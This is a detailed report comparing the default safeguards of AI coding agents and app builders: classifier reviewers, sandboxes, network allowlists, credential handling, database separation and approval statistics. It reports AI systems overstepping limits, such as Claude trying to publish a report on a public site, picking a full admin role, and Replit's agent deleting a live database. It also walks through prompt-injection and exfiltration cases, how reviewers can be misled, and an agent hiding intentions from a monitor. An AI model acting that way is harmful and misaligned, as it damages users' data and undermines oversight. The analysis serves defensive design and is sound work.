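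The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue persuasively for a harmful action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. For example, if a planted file tells the agent to send passwords to a web address, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive any command that would send passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

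A drawback of this design is that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier some additional facts, including whether the destination of a code upload is public and whether a command might discard unsaved work. The agent itself still reads tool results, so a separate check scans them for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious.

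By default, the classifier treats only the repository in use and its linked remote copies as trusted. More than twenty block rules cover actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, searches for usable credentials and deployments to production. The classifier checks an action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

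The review has a fast stage and a slow stage. In the fast stage, the classifier answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, in the slow stage, it reasons through the same material before deciding. The slow stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the fast stage had caught.

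When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is present, it ends the process. Even in auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before certain dangerous deletions and refuses them if nobody answers within two minutes.

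One exception allows packages that the project already lists as dependencies, but it would not cover the charting package with the hostile installation script, because the agent found that package on another site. The classifier therefore has to decide whether a request for charts authorises the installation, and it receives the installation command but not the script inside the package. If it approves, the script can read and send the key, because the sandbox is off by default and the classifier does not monitor a program once it has started.

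### Auto-review in Codex and Cursor

Codex and Cursor both call their automated reviewer Auto-review, and in both the sandbox applies before the reviewer does. Auto-review is optional in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, enabling it leaves the file and network limits unchanged, and a second Codex agent answers the requests that would otherwise go to the user. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review.

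If a Codex command needs to leave the sandbox, the main agent sends a request to the reviewer. If the reviewer approves it, the command runs outside the sandbox without the user's involvement. If the reviewer refuses, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer method or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can select a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse it.

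OpenAI gives its Codex reviewer more information than Anthropic gives its classifier. The reviewer receives a shortened transcript that includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can therefore check where a name like "abc123" came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. Trębacz and colleagues report that attack tests revealed ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They do not trace this to the tool results, so the finding does not show which design is safer.

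Cursor checks calls against its allowlist first, then tries the sandbox, and sends the remaining calls to a classifier. Commands that need full network access, administrator rights or write access outside the workspace go straight to the classifier, which also reviews reruns of commands that failed inside the sandbox. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else. Cursor asks the user only if the agent still tries to proceed with the blocked call.

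Cursor's classifier can also open files on the user's machine. Gomes and McPeak give the example of `python script.py`, which is safe or dangerous depending on what the file contains. Anthropic's classifier, as originally designed, has access to the contents only if the agent wrote the script during the session. Neither classifier can inspect a package that the machine has not yet downloaded.

Users can instruct Cursor's classifier in plain English, for example to ask for their approval before running any command for Amazon's cloud. This helps people who can't write command patterns. Unlike a fixed rule, however, such an instruction makes a block more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Cursor also combines the user's instructions with any included in the project, so a downloaded project could add lenient ones.

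The order of the checks determines how much damage a wrong approval can do. In Codex and Cursor, a wrong approval gives full access only to a command that needed to leave the sandbox. Claude Code has no sandbox by default, so every shell command that the classifier approves runs with the user's full rights.

### Reviewers or enforced limits

Anthropic bases its case for auto mode on the claim that people do not read approval prompts. Users approve nearly all of them, and in a test that Anthropic commissioned, auto mode stopped dangerous commands far more often than paid testers did. OpenAI and Cursor make similar arguments. Trębacz and colleagues add that frustrated users switch to full access or write overly broad rules, which leaves them with less protection than the strict default was meant to provide.

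Anthropic also objects to relying on a sandbox. It calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuration and any task that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. In the replies to *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor's launch post for the feature, one user also objected to the sandbox, writing that it never works properly and confuses the model, and asked to use only the classifier.

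The programmer Simon Willison accepts the first part of this argument but draws a different conclusion. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), he objected that model-based protection does not give the same answer every time, and asked for a default sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. After the August change, he agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

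Willison's example is a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, since the command looks like ordinary setup. As with the charting package, Codex's default would at least block the download until the user approved it, and Cursor's would limit where the helper could send the data.

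Enforced limits also miss some unwanted actions, because they don't account for an action's purpose. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A network allowlist that includes the code-sharing site and the cloud service would permit both actions. Auto mode blocked them because they went beyond what the user had asked for.

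The two kinds of control therefore catch different failures, and the disagreement is mainly about which one new users should get by default. For users who cannot judge a shell command, the stronger default combines both, as Cursor's does. The sandbox limits the harm from commands that run without review, and the reviewer handles most requests to go beyond the sandbox, so the user has to guess at fewer of them. OpenAI runs Codex this way internally. It requires the sandbox, turns on Auto-review and restricts network access to expected destinations, but for its customers the user is the reviewer by default.

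None of the three vendors treats its reviewer as a guarantee. In its launch post, Cursor describes Auto-review as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and advises people who want strict control to use Allowlist and approve calls themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could submit a harmless-looking request, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

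Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Auto mode's rules against unrequested production deployments offer some protection, but users have to recognise when a task affects the live system and switch to Manual mode. Experienced engineers can usually do this, but a beginner whose project folder contains the live database password may not know that there is a separate system to protect.

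## Defaults of agents that run in the vendor's cloud

Some coding agents work on the vendor's computers instead of the user's. Examples are Codex cloud, Claude Code on the web, GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Cursor's cloud agents, Google's Jules, and Cognition's Devin. The user describes a task, often in a browser, and can then close their laptop. The vendor starts a temporary machine and copies the project onto it, usually from GitHub. The agent edits that copy and runs the tests there.

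The agent usually returns its work as a branch, a separate line of changes in Git. The project's owners then receive a pull request, which is a request to merge the branch into the main version. Many companies deploy the main version automatically, so merging can put the agent's code into production.

These agents are meant to run unattended, so approval prompts matter less than they do on a laptop. Cursor's cloud agents run all terminal commands without asking, and Cursor's *Secrets & Network* warns that this increases the risk of leaks through prompt injection. Safety depends mainly on the restrictions on the machine, the credentials the user supplies and review before merging.

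### Five products compared

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes Codex cloud's network settings, and Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Environments* (2026) explains how the service handles credentials. GitHub documents Copilot's firewall, and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* covers branches and approvals. Cursor's *Security overview* describes how its cloud agents run, and Google's *FAQ* describes how Jules runs.

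| | Codex cloud | Claude Code on the web | Copilot cloud agent | Cursor cloud agents | Jules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and date | OpenAI, undated; Vaughan, May 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 | GitHub and Microsoft, undated | Cursor, undated | Google, undated |
| Isolation | Container managed by OpenAI | Virtual machine for each session | GitHub Actions environment | Small virtual machine for each agent | New virtual machine for each task |
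| Internet during setup | Open | Allowlist | Not covered by the firewall | Dependencies installed in advance | Open |
| Internet during the agent's work | Off | Allowlist | Allowlist for the agent's shell commands | Open | Open |
| Default allowlist | None; about 70 domains if the user picks the preset | More than 100 domains | Package and container registries, certificate authorities, browser downloads | None; the desktop sandbox's list is optional | None |
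| How credentials reach the task | Secrets during setup only; environment variables throughout | A proxy outside the machine adds them; environment variables are readable | A GitHub credential that allows only simple pushes | Environment variables, with some values hidden from the model | Environment variables, if the user enables them for the task |
| Branches the agent may write to | OpenAI's security page names no limit | Any branch that GitHub's own rules leave open | Only branches whose names start with `copilot/` | Pushes its own branch | Google's FAQ names no limit |
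| Who approves a merge | The repository's rules decide | The repository's rules decide | Someone other than the person who requested the work | A person reviews a draft pull request | The repository's rules decide |

Google is closing Jules, its AI coding agent (Hale, 2026, *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*). The last day to finish projects before the service becomes read-only is 11 November 2027, according to 24 Канал's *Google закриває AI-агента Jules менш ніж за два роки після запуску* (2026). Google is concentrating on Antigravity instead. Developers can already run an Antigravity agent in a remote sandbox with configurable network rules, according to Google's *Environments in managed agents*.

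The defaults differ most in network access. Codex cloud is offline while the agent works, whereas a Cursor cloud agent can reach any address unless the user or an administrator restricts it. Cursor's cloud default is looser than its desktop default, which lets sandboxed commands reach only addresses on an allowlist. Cursor offers the same allowlist for cloud agents, but a user or administrator has to select it.

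### What stays behind on the user's computer

The main benefit of running an agent in the cloud is that it cannot reach the files on the user's own computer. The cloud machine has a copy of the project but no `~/.aws/credentials`, private login keys or personal documents. If the agent runs a command that deletes everything it can reach, the user loses that session's work and can start again from the repository.

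Keys that someone has committed to a project are copied to the cloud with it, which is why Google told Jules users not to commit secrets. Claude Code uploads the local repository if a user starts a cloud session from a folder with no remote repository, or from a GitHub repository where Anthropic's app is not installed. The upload normally includes the history of every branch and uncommitted changes to the files Git tracks. On macOS and Linux, but not on native Windows, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names typical of credentials, such as `.env`.

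A new machine may start from a saved disk instead of a clean one. After a Claude Code setup script finishes, Anthropic saves a copy of the disk and starts later sessions from it for about seven days. Cursor keeps its disk snapshots until they have gone unused for 90 days. Reusing a disk saves installation time, but a malicious program introduced during setup could also be present in later sessions.

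### How a task runs in Codex cloud

Codex cloud separates the preparation of the machine from the agent's work:

1. Codex starts a container and checks out the branch the user has chosen.
2. It runs the setup script with full internet access. The script installs the project's dependencies and can use the secrets and environment variables the user has stored.
3. Codex removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access.
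4. The agent reads the project, edits files and runs tests. It can still read the environment variables.
5. The user reviews the changes and the work log.

For later tasks, Codex can restore a saved container instead of repeating the setup. An optional maintenance script then updates the dependencies.

Setup may need a credential to download private dependencies. In the forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a user describes projects that depend on other private repositories, so the setup script needs a GitHub token. After the downloads, most editing and testing can proceed without the token.

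The agent's work carries a different risk from setup because the setup script is a fixed list of commands, while the agent chooses its commands after reading material that may contain hidden instructions. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report that tricks Codex into sending information from the project to an attacker's server. OpenAI's *Codex*, the product's full documentation as of March 2026, lists two default protections against this risk. The agent has no access to secrets, so it cannot leak them, and it has no internet access, so it cannot send the project's code to that server.

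Both depend on the user storing the key as a secret, because a key stored as an environment variable stays available to the agent. A setup script can also leave a copy of the key behind. For example, the forum user's method writes the GitHub token into Git's settings file, where it could remain after Codex removes the original secret.

Setup is the less protected phase. If the project already lists the charting package with the hostile installation script, Codex installs it while internet access is on and the secrets are present. The script finds no cloud key in the usual folder, but it could steal the GitHub token. If the agent discovers the package after setup, it cannot download it, which prevents the theft but also keeps the agent from adding the charts. The user may then decide to give the agent internet access.

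### Keys that stay outside the machine

Claude Code on the web can let the agent use a key without giving it a copy. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* said that the product had no dedicated secrets store and told users not to put credentials in environment variables. By 22 November, Anthropic had added "network secrets", which let the user store a key and list the web addresses that need it. When Claude sends a request to one of those addresses, a proxy outside the virtual machine attaches the key.

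A network secret works only after setup has finished, because the setup script runs before Claude Code connects to the proxy. This is the reverse of the timing in Codex cloud. The secret suits a service that the agent calls while working, but a setup script can't use it to download private code. Adding a network secret also lets the session reach the addresses listed for it, even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block them.

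OpenAI similarly advises developers who build on its agent service to keep outside credentials away from the agent's environment and, where possible, to have a broker add those credentials to approved requests.

Cursor's "runtime secrets" give weaker protection. Cursor replaces their values with a placeholder in the transcript, tool results and commits, so the model does not receive them. But the secrets are still environment variables on the machine, so a program such as the hostile installation script could read one and send it out over the open internet connection. For access to cloud services, Cursor recommends short-lived identity tokens over stored keys, which leaves a thief less time to use a stolen credential.

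Hiding a key doesn't limit what the agent can do with it, and neither does working on a copy of the code. If a user supplies the password to the live database because the tests need a database, and that database accepts connections from the agent's machine, the agent can delete real customers' records. None of the five products can detect from a password alone whether it opens a production system.

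### What an allowed domain permits

One allowed domain can serve millions of accounts and offer many functions. If an agent is allowed to download from a storage service, a domain rule alone does not stop it from uploading to the same service, including to a stranger's account.

An outside researcher reported an attack to Anthropic in which Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files. A planted file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account, and Claude used that key to upload other files from the user's folder. The attack did not breach the virtual machine around Cowork, but the proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination.

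Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account a request used. A new proxy inside the virtual machine forwards requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic put the check there because its servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The fix covers only that service, and every other allowed domain would need its own rule about accounts and functions.

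Anthropic's cloud coding product still allows many such services by default. In November 2026 its list included `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`, wildcards that cover storage anyone with an account can use. Cursor advises its users against a much narrower wildcard, one for Amazon storage in a single region, because it would give a manipulated agent access to every storage container there. By that standard, Anthropic's default is too broad for a project with confidential code. A user who knows which domains the project needs can clear the "Allow package managers" box and list only those.

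Codex cloud users who turn on internet access can also limit the agent to the HTTP methods normally used for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads. A program could still leak a small amount of data by hiding it in the address it requests.

Some traffic bypasses the allowlist. In Claude Code on the web, connectors to outside services go through Anthropic's servers, and GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy. Anthropic warns that even with network access disabled, Claude Code can still contact Anthropic's own service, and data may leave that way. Copilot's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot reports the address and the command in the pull request. This helps a reviewer notice an attempted leak, but GitHub acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

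### From a branch to the live system

Copilot has the clearest documented separation between the agent's work and the main version of the code. The agent can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`. The person who requested a pull request cannot approve it, and GitHub states that another reviewer must do so before the merge. When Copilot pushes changes, GitHub's automated workflows by default do not run until a person approves them. Workflows can have access to secrets, so a harmful change to one could cause damage before anyone merges it.

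Claude Code on the web has instead loosened its default limits on pushes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) described a proxy that checked that the agent was pushing only to the configured branch, and according to the July 2026 documentation, pushes were still restricted to the session's working branch. By November, the proxy rejected branch deletions but no longer limited which branches a push could update. Anthropic now directs users to GitHub's branch protection rules to set those limits. Teams that already have such rules may notice no difference, but if a beginner has never set one up, an agent could push straight to the main branch. If a hosting service deploys that branch automatically, the change would go live without a merge or a review.

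Claude Code's optional Auto-fix feature can also affect production, through pull request comments. When it is on, Claude responds to failed tests and reviewers' comments on a pull request, and may reply from the user's GitHub account. Some companies use comments to start deployments, so a reply could trigger one. Anthropic advises users to consider leaving Auto-fix off in repositories where a comment can deploy infrastructure.

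Cursor's cloud agents open a draft pull request for a person to review. Reviewing it requires as much expertise as answering an approval prompt, and often more, because the reviewer may face hundreds of changed lines instead of one command. Users who cannot read code can check whether a web page's charts appear, but they are unlikely to spot a weakness in how the page handles passwords.

According to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), GitHub has automatically scanned code from agents such as Claude and Codex since June 2026, as it already did for Copilot. The scan looks for security flaws and exposed secrets, and checks new dependencies against a database of known vulnerabilities. It would probably miss the hostile charting package until someone had reported it.

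## Products for people who do not program

App builders such as Replit, Lovable, Bolt and v0 turn a plain-language description into a working web app. They also host the app and its database, so someone who has never opened a terminal can run a booking site with real customers. Claude Cowork uses a similar agent for office work on the user's own computer. Many users of these products cannot read the commands or code that the agent produces, so they depend more on the default settings than programmers, who might notice a mistake.

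### Why approval prompts suit programmers better

According to Anthropic, Claude Code could rely on approval prompts at first because its average user is a developer. Developers can read shell commands, know that `rm -rf` deletes whole folders, and already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week. But even developers became careless as they saw more prompts.

Anthropic doubts that the same approach works for Cowork's users. It says they shouldn't have to judge a command like `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and all the folders below it. With a slash in place of the dot, it would search the whole disk. An accountant who sees this in a prompt can only guess whether it is safe. They can't refuse every such request without making the product useless, and the prompt serves no purpose if they approve them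 all.

If a product explained each command in plain language, the explanation could be wrong, because it would come from a model that may have misjudged the command or followed hidden instructions. Anthropic concludes that administrators should set an "absolute and always-on" boundary where an exception requires expertise the typical user lacks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* summarises the principle that the strength of containment should depend on how much meaningful oversight the user can provide.

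### Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork's first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. The only user files available inside it were those in the folder the user had selected and in a `.claude` folder. Passwords and keys stayed in the keychain, the computer's protected credential store, and the virtual machine received a limited token for each session. Unlike in Claude Code, the agent could not ask to run a command outside the virtual machine, because no component could grant an exception.

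Anthropic accepts that a compromised Claude could still damage anything in the selected folder, and offers three levels of access: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The last presumably lets the agent overwrite a file's contents, so it does not replace a backup. Users still make one security decision, but it is about a folder, which most office workers understand. Someone who creates a new folder for each task risks much less than someone who selects all their documents.

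Anthropic later moved two parts of Cowork outside the virtual machine. One was the agent loop, the program that exchanges messages with the model and passes on its tool calls. When the loop ran inside, Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Now Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the added security risk minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that the agent's code can reach. However, Cowork now has a process outside the boundary, as Claude Code does, so its safety depends more on how Anthropic has written that process.

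The other part was the local MCP servers, which were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, could break when the machine updated, and could not work with local processes such as a database on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and relies on administrators to decide which ones to allow. That is reasonable in a company with an IT department, but a freelancer has no administrator, and deciding whether to trust a helper program takes expertise that Anthropic does not expect Cowork's users to have.

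### What separating development from production requires

A virtual machine protects the files outside it, but an app builder's agent often works on a database that real customers are using. Keeping its mistakes away from their records takes four things:

- Two databases. One serves the live app, and the agent experiments in the other with invented or copied records.
- Two sets of credentials. A second database gives little protection if the development copy also has the live database's password. The same applies to keys for email and payment services.
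- A deliberate publishing step. Changes to the database's structure, meaning its tables, columns and access rules, must eventually reach the live app, and someone should decide when.
- Backups that the agent cannot delete. Some mistakes will get through, and a backup is no help if the agent can remove it along with the data.

### The defaults in Replit, Lovable and Bolt

Replit separates the development and production databases by default, and Lovable does not. Replit explains the setup in *Development and production databases* and documents recovery separately. Lovable offers drafts, which are optional copies of a project for trying out changes. According to Lovable's database guide, edits in the main version reach the same database that the published app uses. The last row of the table lists questions that these pages leave open.

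| | Replit | Lovable, main version | Lovable, draft with its own database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and date | Replit, late 2026 | Lovable, December 2026 | Lovable, December 2026 |
| Is this the default for new projects? | Yes: separate development and production databases | Yes: one database for building and for the live app | No: the user has to create a draft |
| Older projects | Moved to separate databases, some by hand | Projects with two databases moved to one on 23 October 2026 | In September 2026, drafts still shared the live database |
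| What the agent can do to live records | Read them, but not change them | Change them | Copy some into the draft if the user asks |
| When a structural change reaches the live database | When the user publishes and approves it | At once | When the user accepts the draft, before publishing |
| What restoring an earlier version brings back | Code, development database and the agent's memory | Code and backend functions | After acceptance: code and backend functions |
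| How to recover live records | Return to any second of the past 7 days; on by default | Restore a daily backup | Restore a daily backup; Lovable takes no extra one at acceptance |
| Open questions | Can the agent turn off the recovery history? | Does the agent ask before deleting records? Can it delete backups? | Can the agent delete backups? |

Bolt automatically creates a database when a project needs one, on every plan. According to Bolt, restoring an earlier version of a project does not change its current database. Restoring a version in Replit or Lovable also leaves live data unchanged. A beginner who deletes customer records and then restores yesterday's version will recover yesterday's pages but not the deleted records. Replit has a separate tool for recovering data, but its history expires after seven days by default.

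Replit's recovery history is the strongest default in the table, but it has limits. A restore replaces the whole live database, including records that customers have added since the restore point, and Replit warns that users cannot restore just a single missing table. After a restore, users can go back to an earlier point but not to a later one. They can view the old data before restoring, and they can also shorten the history or turn it off.

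According to Replit's changelog entry *September 4, 2026* (2026), users can also schedule a daily full backup, which is off by default. If someone deletes the whole production database by mistake, Replit's support staff can recover it within seven days.

The builders also differ in who can make a change live. Bolt lets only a project's owner and co-owners publish. In Lovable, anyone who can edit a project can accept a draft without approval, and accepting it can change the live database.

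### One renamed column in each builder

Suppose a hairdresser has built a booking app and asks the agent to rename the database column `phone` to `mobile`. In Replit, the change goes through these steps:

1. The agent renames the column in the development database and adjusts the code. In its sessions, the variable `DATABASE_URL`, which contains the database's address and password, points to the development database. The published app has a variable of the same name that points to the live one.
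2. The hairdresser tries the app with invented bookings.
3. When the hairdresser chooses to publish, Replit compares the two structures and asks whether `mobile` is the old `phone` column under a new name. Without that confirmation, the change drops the customers' phone numbers.
4. The hairdresser can open a temporary copy of the live app with the change applied and check that the numbers are still there.
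5. After the hairdresser approves, Replit changes the live database, sometimes with a short interruption.

The question in step 3 is itself an approval prompt, and a wrong answer loses real data. It is easier to answer than a question about a shell command because it concerns the hairdresser's own customers, and the hairdresser can check the result in the temporary copy without reading code. But a user in a hurry can skip that check.

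In Lovable's main version, the agent works on the live database from the start. By default it refuses to rename or drop a column, because this could break the published app. If the user asks it to rename `phone` to `mobile`, it adds a `mobile` column, copies the numbers into it and leaves `phone` in place. For this request, Lovable's default is arguably safer than Replit's, since no answer from the user can delete the numbers.

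Until the hairdresser publishes the new version, visitors still use the old one, so a number that a customer enters may reach only the old column. Users can also let the agent make such changes directly, either by approving each one or by always allowing them. If the agent then renames the column, the published pages that look for `phone` may fail until the hairdresser publishes the new version.

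Separating development data from live data matters more when the agent deletes records. Suppose a hairdresser asks the agent to delete the test bookings and it misjudges which ones are tests. Replit's agent can delete only development records. To remove bookings from the live database, the hairdresser has to turn on editing in the database tool and select them personally.

Lovable's agent could delete a hairdresser's real bookings in the main version of a booking app. Its default refusals cover changes to the database's structure, but the database guide describes no similar refusal for changes to records. Recovering the bookings would mean restoring a daily backup, which would erase any bookings made since. A draft with its own database would protect the real bookings, but only if the hairdresser had created one beforehand.

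### What a draft leaves connected

Lovable introduced drafts with their own databases in its 16 November announcement, *Now you can explore any idea in parallel without touching what's live* (2026). Lovable promises that nothing goes live until the user accepts a draft and publishes, and that a user who regrets accepting can go back to the earlier version before publishing.

The more detailed documentation contradicts both statements for drafts that have changed the database. Accepting such a draft immediately changes the structure of the live database, and going back to an earlier version restores the code but not the database. Lovable advises users to export the database before they accept. This precaution matters most for beginners, but they have to know about it and do it themselves.

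Some drafts still work on live data, either because the project uses the owner's own account with Supabase, a database hosting service, or because Lovable cannot set up a separate copy. A banner about example data appears only on drafts that have their own database. This is a weak warning, because users have to notice that the banner is missing when a test can damage real records.

Every draft also uses the live credentials for other services. If the hairdresser tests appointment reminders through a connected email service, the service sends real emails. This does little harm while the draft contains only invented customers, but if the hairdresser asks Lovable to copy real records into it, a test could send reminders to actual clients. Lovable asks before it copies personal details, and it blocks most messages that drafts send through its built-in email system. Its built-in payments run in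 test mode, but a draft connected to a user's own Stripe account with a live key charges real money.

### How older projects moved

Replit started separating development from production in July 2025, after its agent deleted a customer's live database. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the feature as then in beta. Until December 2025, Replit hosted development databases with Neon, an outside provider. Under that arrangement, development and production could share one database, and a copy of somebody else's app could stay connected to the original app's data.

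Replit automatically moves the older development databases to its own systems when the owner opens the app. Owners of some copied apps had to act themselves. Replit shut down the shared databases on 8 June 2026, and its *Fix a published app using a shared database* warned that anyone who did not act could lose data permanently.

Those owners first had to compare two database addresses to see whether the warning applied to them. If the data they needed was only in the old database, they had to export it with the shell command `pg_dump`, delete an old setting, import the data with `pg_restore` and publish again. Publishing could also overwrite existing production data. People who had chosen Replit to avoid such commands now had to run them correctly on their only copy of their customers' records. Some apps may still share a database between development and production, and Replit tells owners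 how to check.

Lovable moved in the other direction when, on 23 October 2026, it retired a setup it had tested with a Test database for building and a Live database for the published app. Projects with both now run on Live alone, as new projects already did. If a user had kept important records only in Test and did nothing, the published app could be left with an empty database. Lovable promised to restore a Test database on request before 1 December, when it deleted them.

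Lovable gave little explanation beyond saying that it was taking the two environments in a different direction. Drafts were meant to replace them, but Lovable's *Explore changes with drafts*, from September, shows that drafts shared the live data at first. So Lovable withdrew its permanent separation in October, and by mid-November it was promoting a temporary, optional version.

### The case against strict separation

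Keeping test and production databases separate can cause problems that beginners are poorly equipped to solve. The two databases can contain different records, and it is not always obvious which one is on screen. In *Supabase dual-DB gotcha*, Jakub describes spending two hours on an empty list in a published Lovable app because the data was in the test database. A Replit user reported a similar problem in the forum thread *Database Sync after deployment*. Records the user expected in production were missing, and it was unclear whether the agent could see the live database. The reply explained that publishing can copy new tables and columns to production but does not automatically copy the records.

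Changing a database's structure can be difficult too. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, an experienced user wrote that after trying Replit's own database, they understood why so many non-technical users struggled to publish. They found a large gap in the process for changing tables and fields. Production databases were still in beta then, and Replit now guides users through these changes. Publishing still leaves out some parts of a database, such as functions and triggers, which are small programs stored in it. An app that relies on them may work in development but fail once it is live, and a beginner is unlikely to guess why.

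Some faults appear only with real records. For example, a customer's unusual phone number may break a page that works with invented test numbers. Replit lets the agent investigate through a read replica, a copy of the live database that stays up to date but that the agent cannot change. This makes diagnosis much easier, although the user still has to correct the record. The replica protects records from changes more than it protects their privacy, because the agent can read everything customers have typed into the app. That text could also include hidden instructions to the agent.

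Replit provides the development database for free but charges for the production database's storage and computing time. Recovery history and scheduled backups take up more storage, so the owner of a small app might shorten the history or turn it off to save money.

Separation is even harder when users have to set it up themselves. Lovable's *What if I want to test changes to my database* suggests creating a second Supabase project, connecting a second Lovable project to it, and repeating the tested changes in the live Supabase and Lovable projects. The Product Compass, a product management newsletter, reported many errors, confusing options and weeks of research before it had a working method for Lovable. It still recommended simple separation to keep ongoing work from affecting the live app.

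These few accounts come from people who chose to post about their problems, so they show what kind of harm to expect but not how often beginners get stuck. Jakub lost two hours, whereas a shop that loses its orders may never get them all back. That difference justifies separation by default for a live app with real customers. A single database is easier to use and does little harm for a private prototype with nothing in it worth keeping.

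The builder can also do much of the extra work. Replit, for example, creates both databases and sets their addresses. Netlify, a web hosting company, gives unfinished work its own database branch so that an agent's run cannot affect production. Its documentation also covers the case where users have entered records on a branch and want them on the live site.

If a builder makes working within the separation too difficult, users may bypass it. Replit warns users not to paste the live database's address, which includes its password, into a chat. A frustrated beginner who does so anyway to get a fault fixed could give the agent the write access that the default was meant to deny.

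## Usage data and surveys: what people do with the defaults

Users can change most of the defaults described so far, and the vendors' logs record how often they do. Anthropic has published detailed figures for Claude Code from before 14 August 2026, when it still started in Manual mode and asked the user about most shell commands and file edits. The figures therefore show how people handled a strict default and how many loosened it.

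### Approvals, allow rules and bypass mode

When auto mode launched in March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In its August announcement, it reported 97%, along with the other figures in the table.

| What Anthropic counted in Claude Code | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | March 2026 | 93% |
| Permission prompts that users approved | August 2026 | 97% |
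| Proposed plans that users rejected | August 2026 | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | June 2026 | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began in bypass mode | June 2026 | 25% |

Many of the allow rules are broad. Anthropic writes that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is almost equivalent. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone with a rule has a broad one, or only of users who had written a rule, in which case about half do. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

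The 62% combines bypass mode, which removes all prompts, with "don't ask again", which may cover only a harmless command that runs the project's tests. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it.

OpenAI's staff loosen their settings too. Trębacz and colleagues found one settings file with a standing approval for `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex session without a sandbox or approval prompts.

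Some developers put their settings files on GitHub, so outsiders can see part of what people do with the defaults. UpGuard (2026), a security company, announced in February that one in five developers had given coding agents unrestricted access to high-risk actions, based on 18,470 Claude Code settings files. SecurityBrief UK described the result more narrowly, saying that one in five had allowed unrestricted file deletion. The sample over-represents people who loosen their settings, since these files record permissions that a user has granted. People who publish a private settings file may also be less careful than most.

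### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't establish this, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user might refuse those 5, plus 25 harmless but unhelpful ones, such as a command that runs the wrong test. A careless user might approve the 5 dangerous requests and refuse 30 unhelpful ones. Both would have a 97% approval rate.

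Anthropic does not give the share of Claude Code's requests that are dangerous, but other data suggest that it is small. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and the agents did many kinds of work besides programming. To test auto mode, Anthropic also collected 52 real cases of Claude overreaching in its employees' sessions. Someone had to notice and label each case, so this is not a full count.

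In the snapshot of OpenAI's internal data that Trębacz and colleagues published, a model automatically reviewed all 720 requests to leave the sandbox. It approved 713 of them, or 99%, which is a larger share than Claude Code's users approved.

Before a large task, Claude can describe in ordinary language what it intends to do, and users reject 39% of these plans. They are evidently willing to refuse when they can judge the question and care about the answer. The higher rejection rate for plans fits Anthropic's explanation that users read plans and click through permission prompts. But users might read both with equal care and still reject more plans, because a plan contains more that can be wrong and rejecting one is often just a way of asking for changes.

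The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Refusals fell by more than half, perhaps because users became less attentive, newer models proposed better commands, or the mix of users changed. To separate these explanations, researchers need prompts they know to be dangerous, as in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

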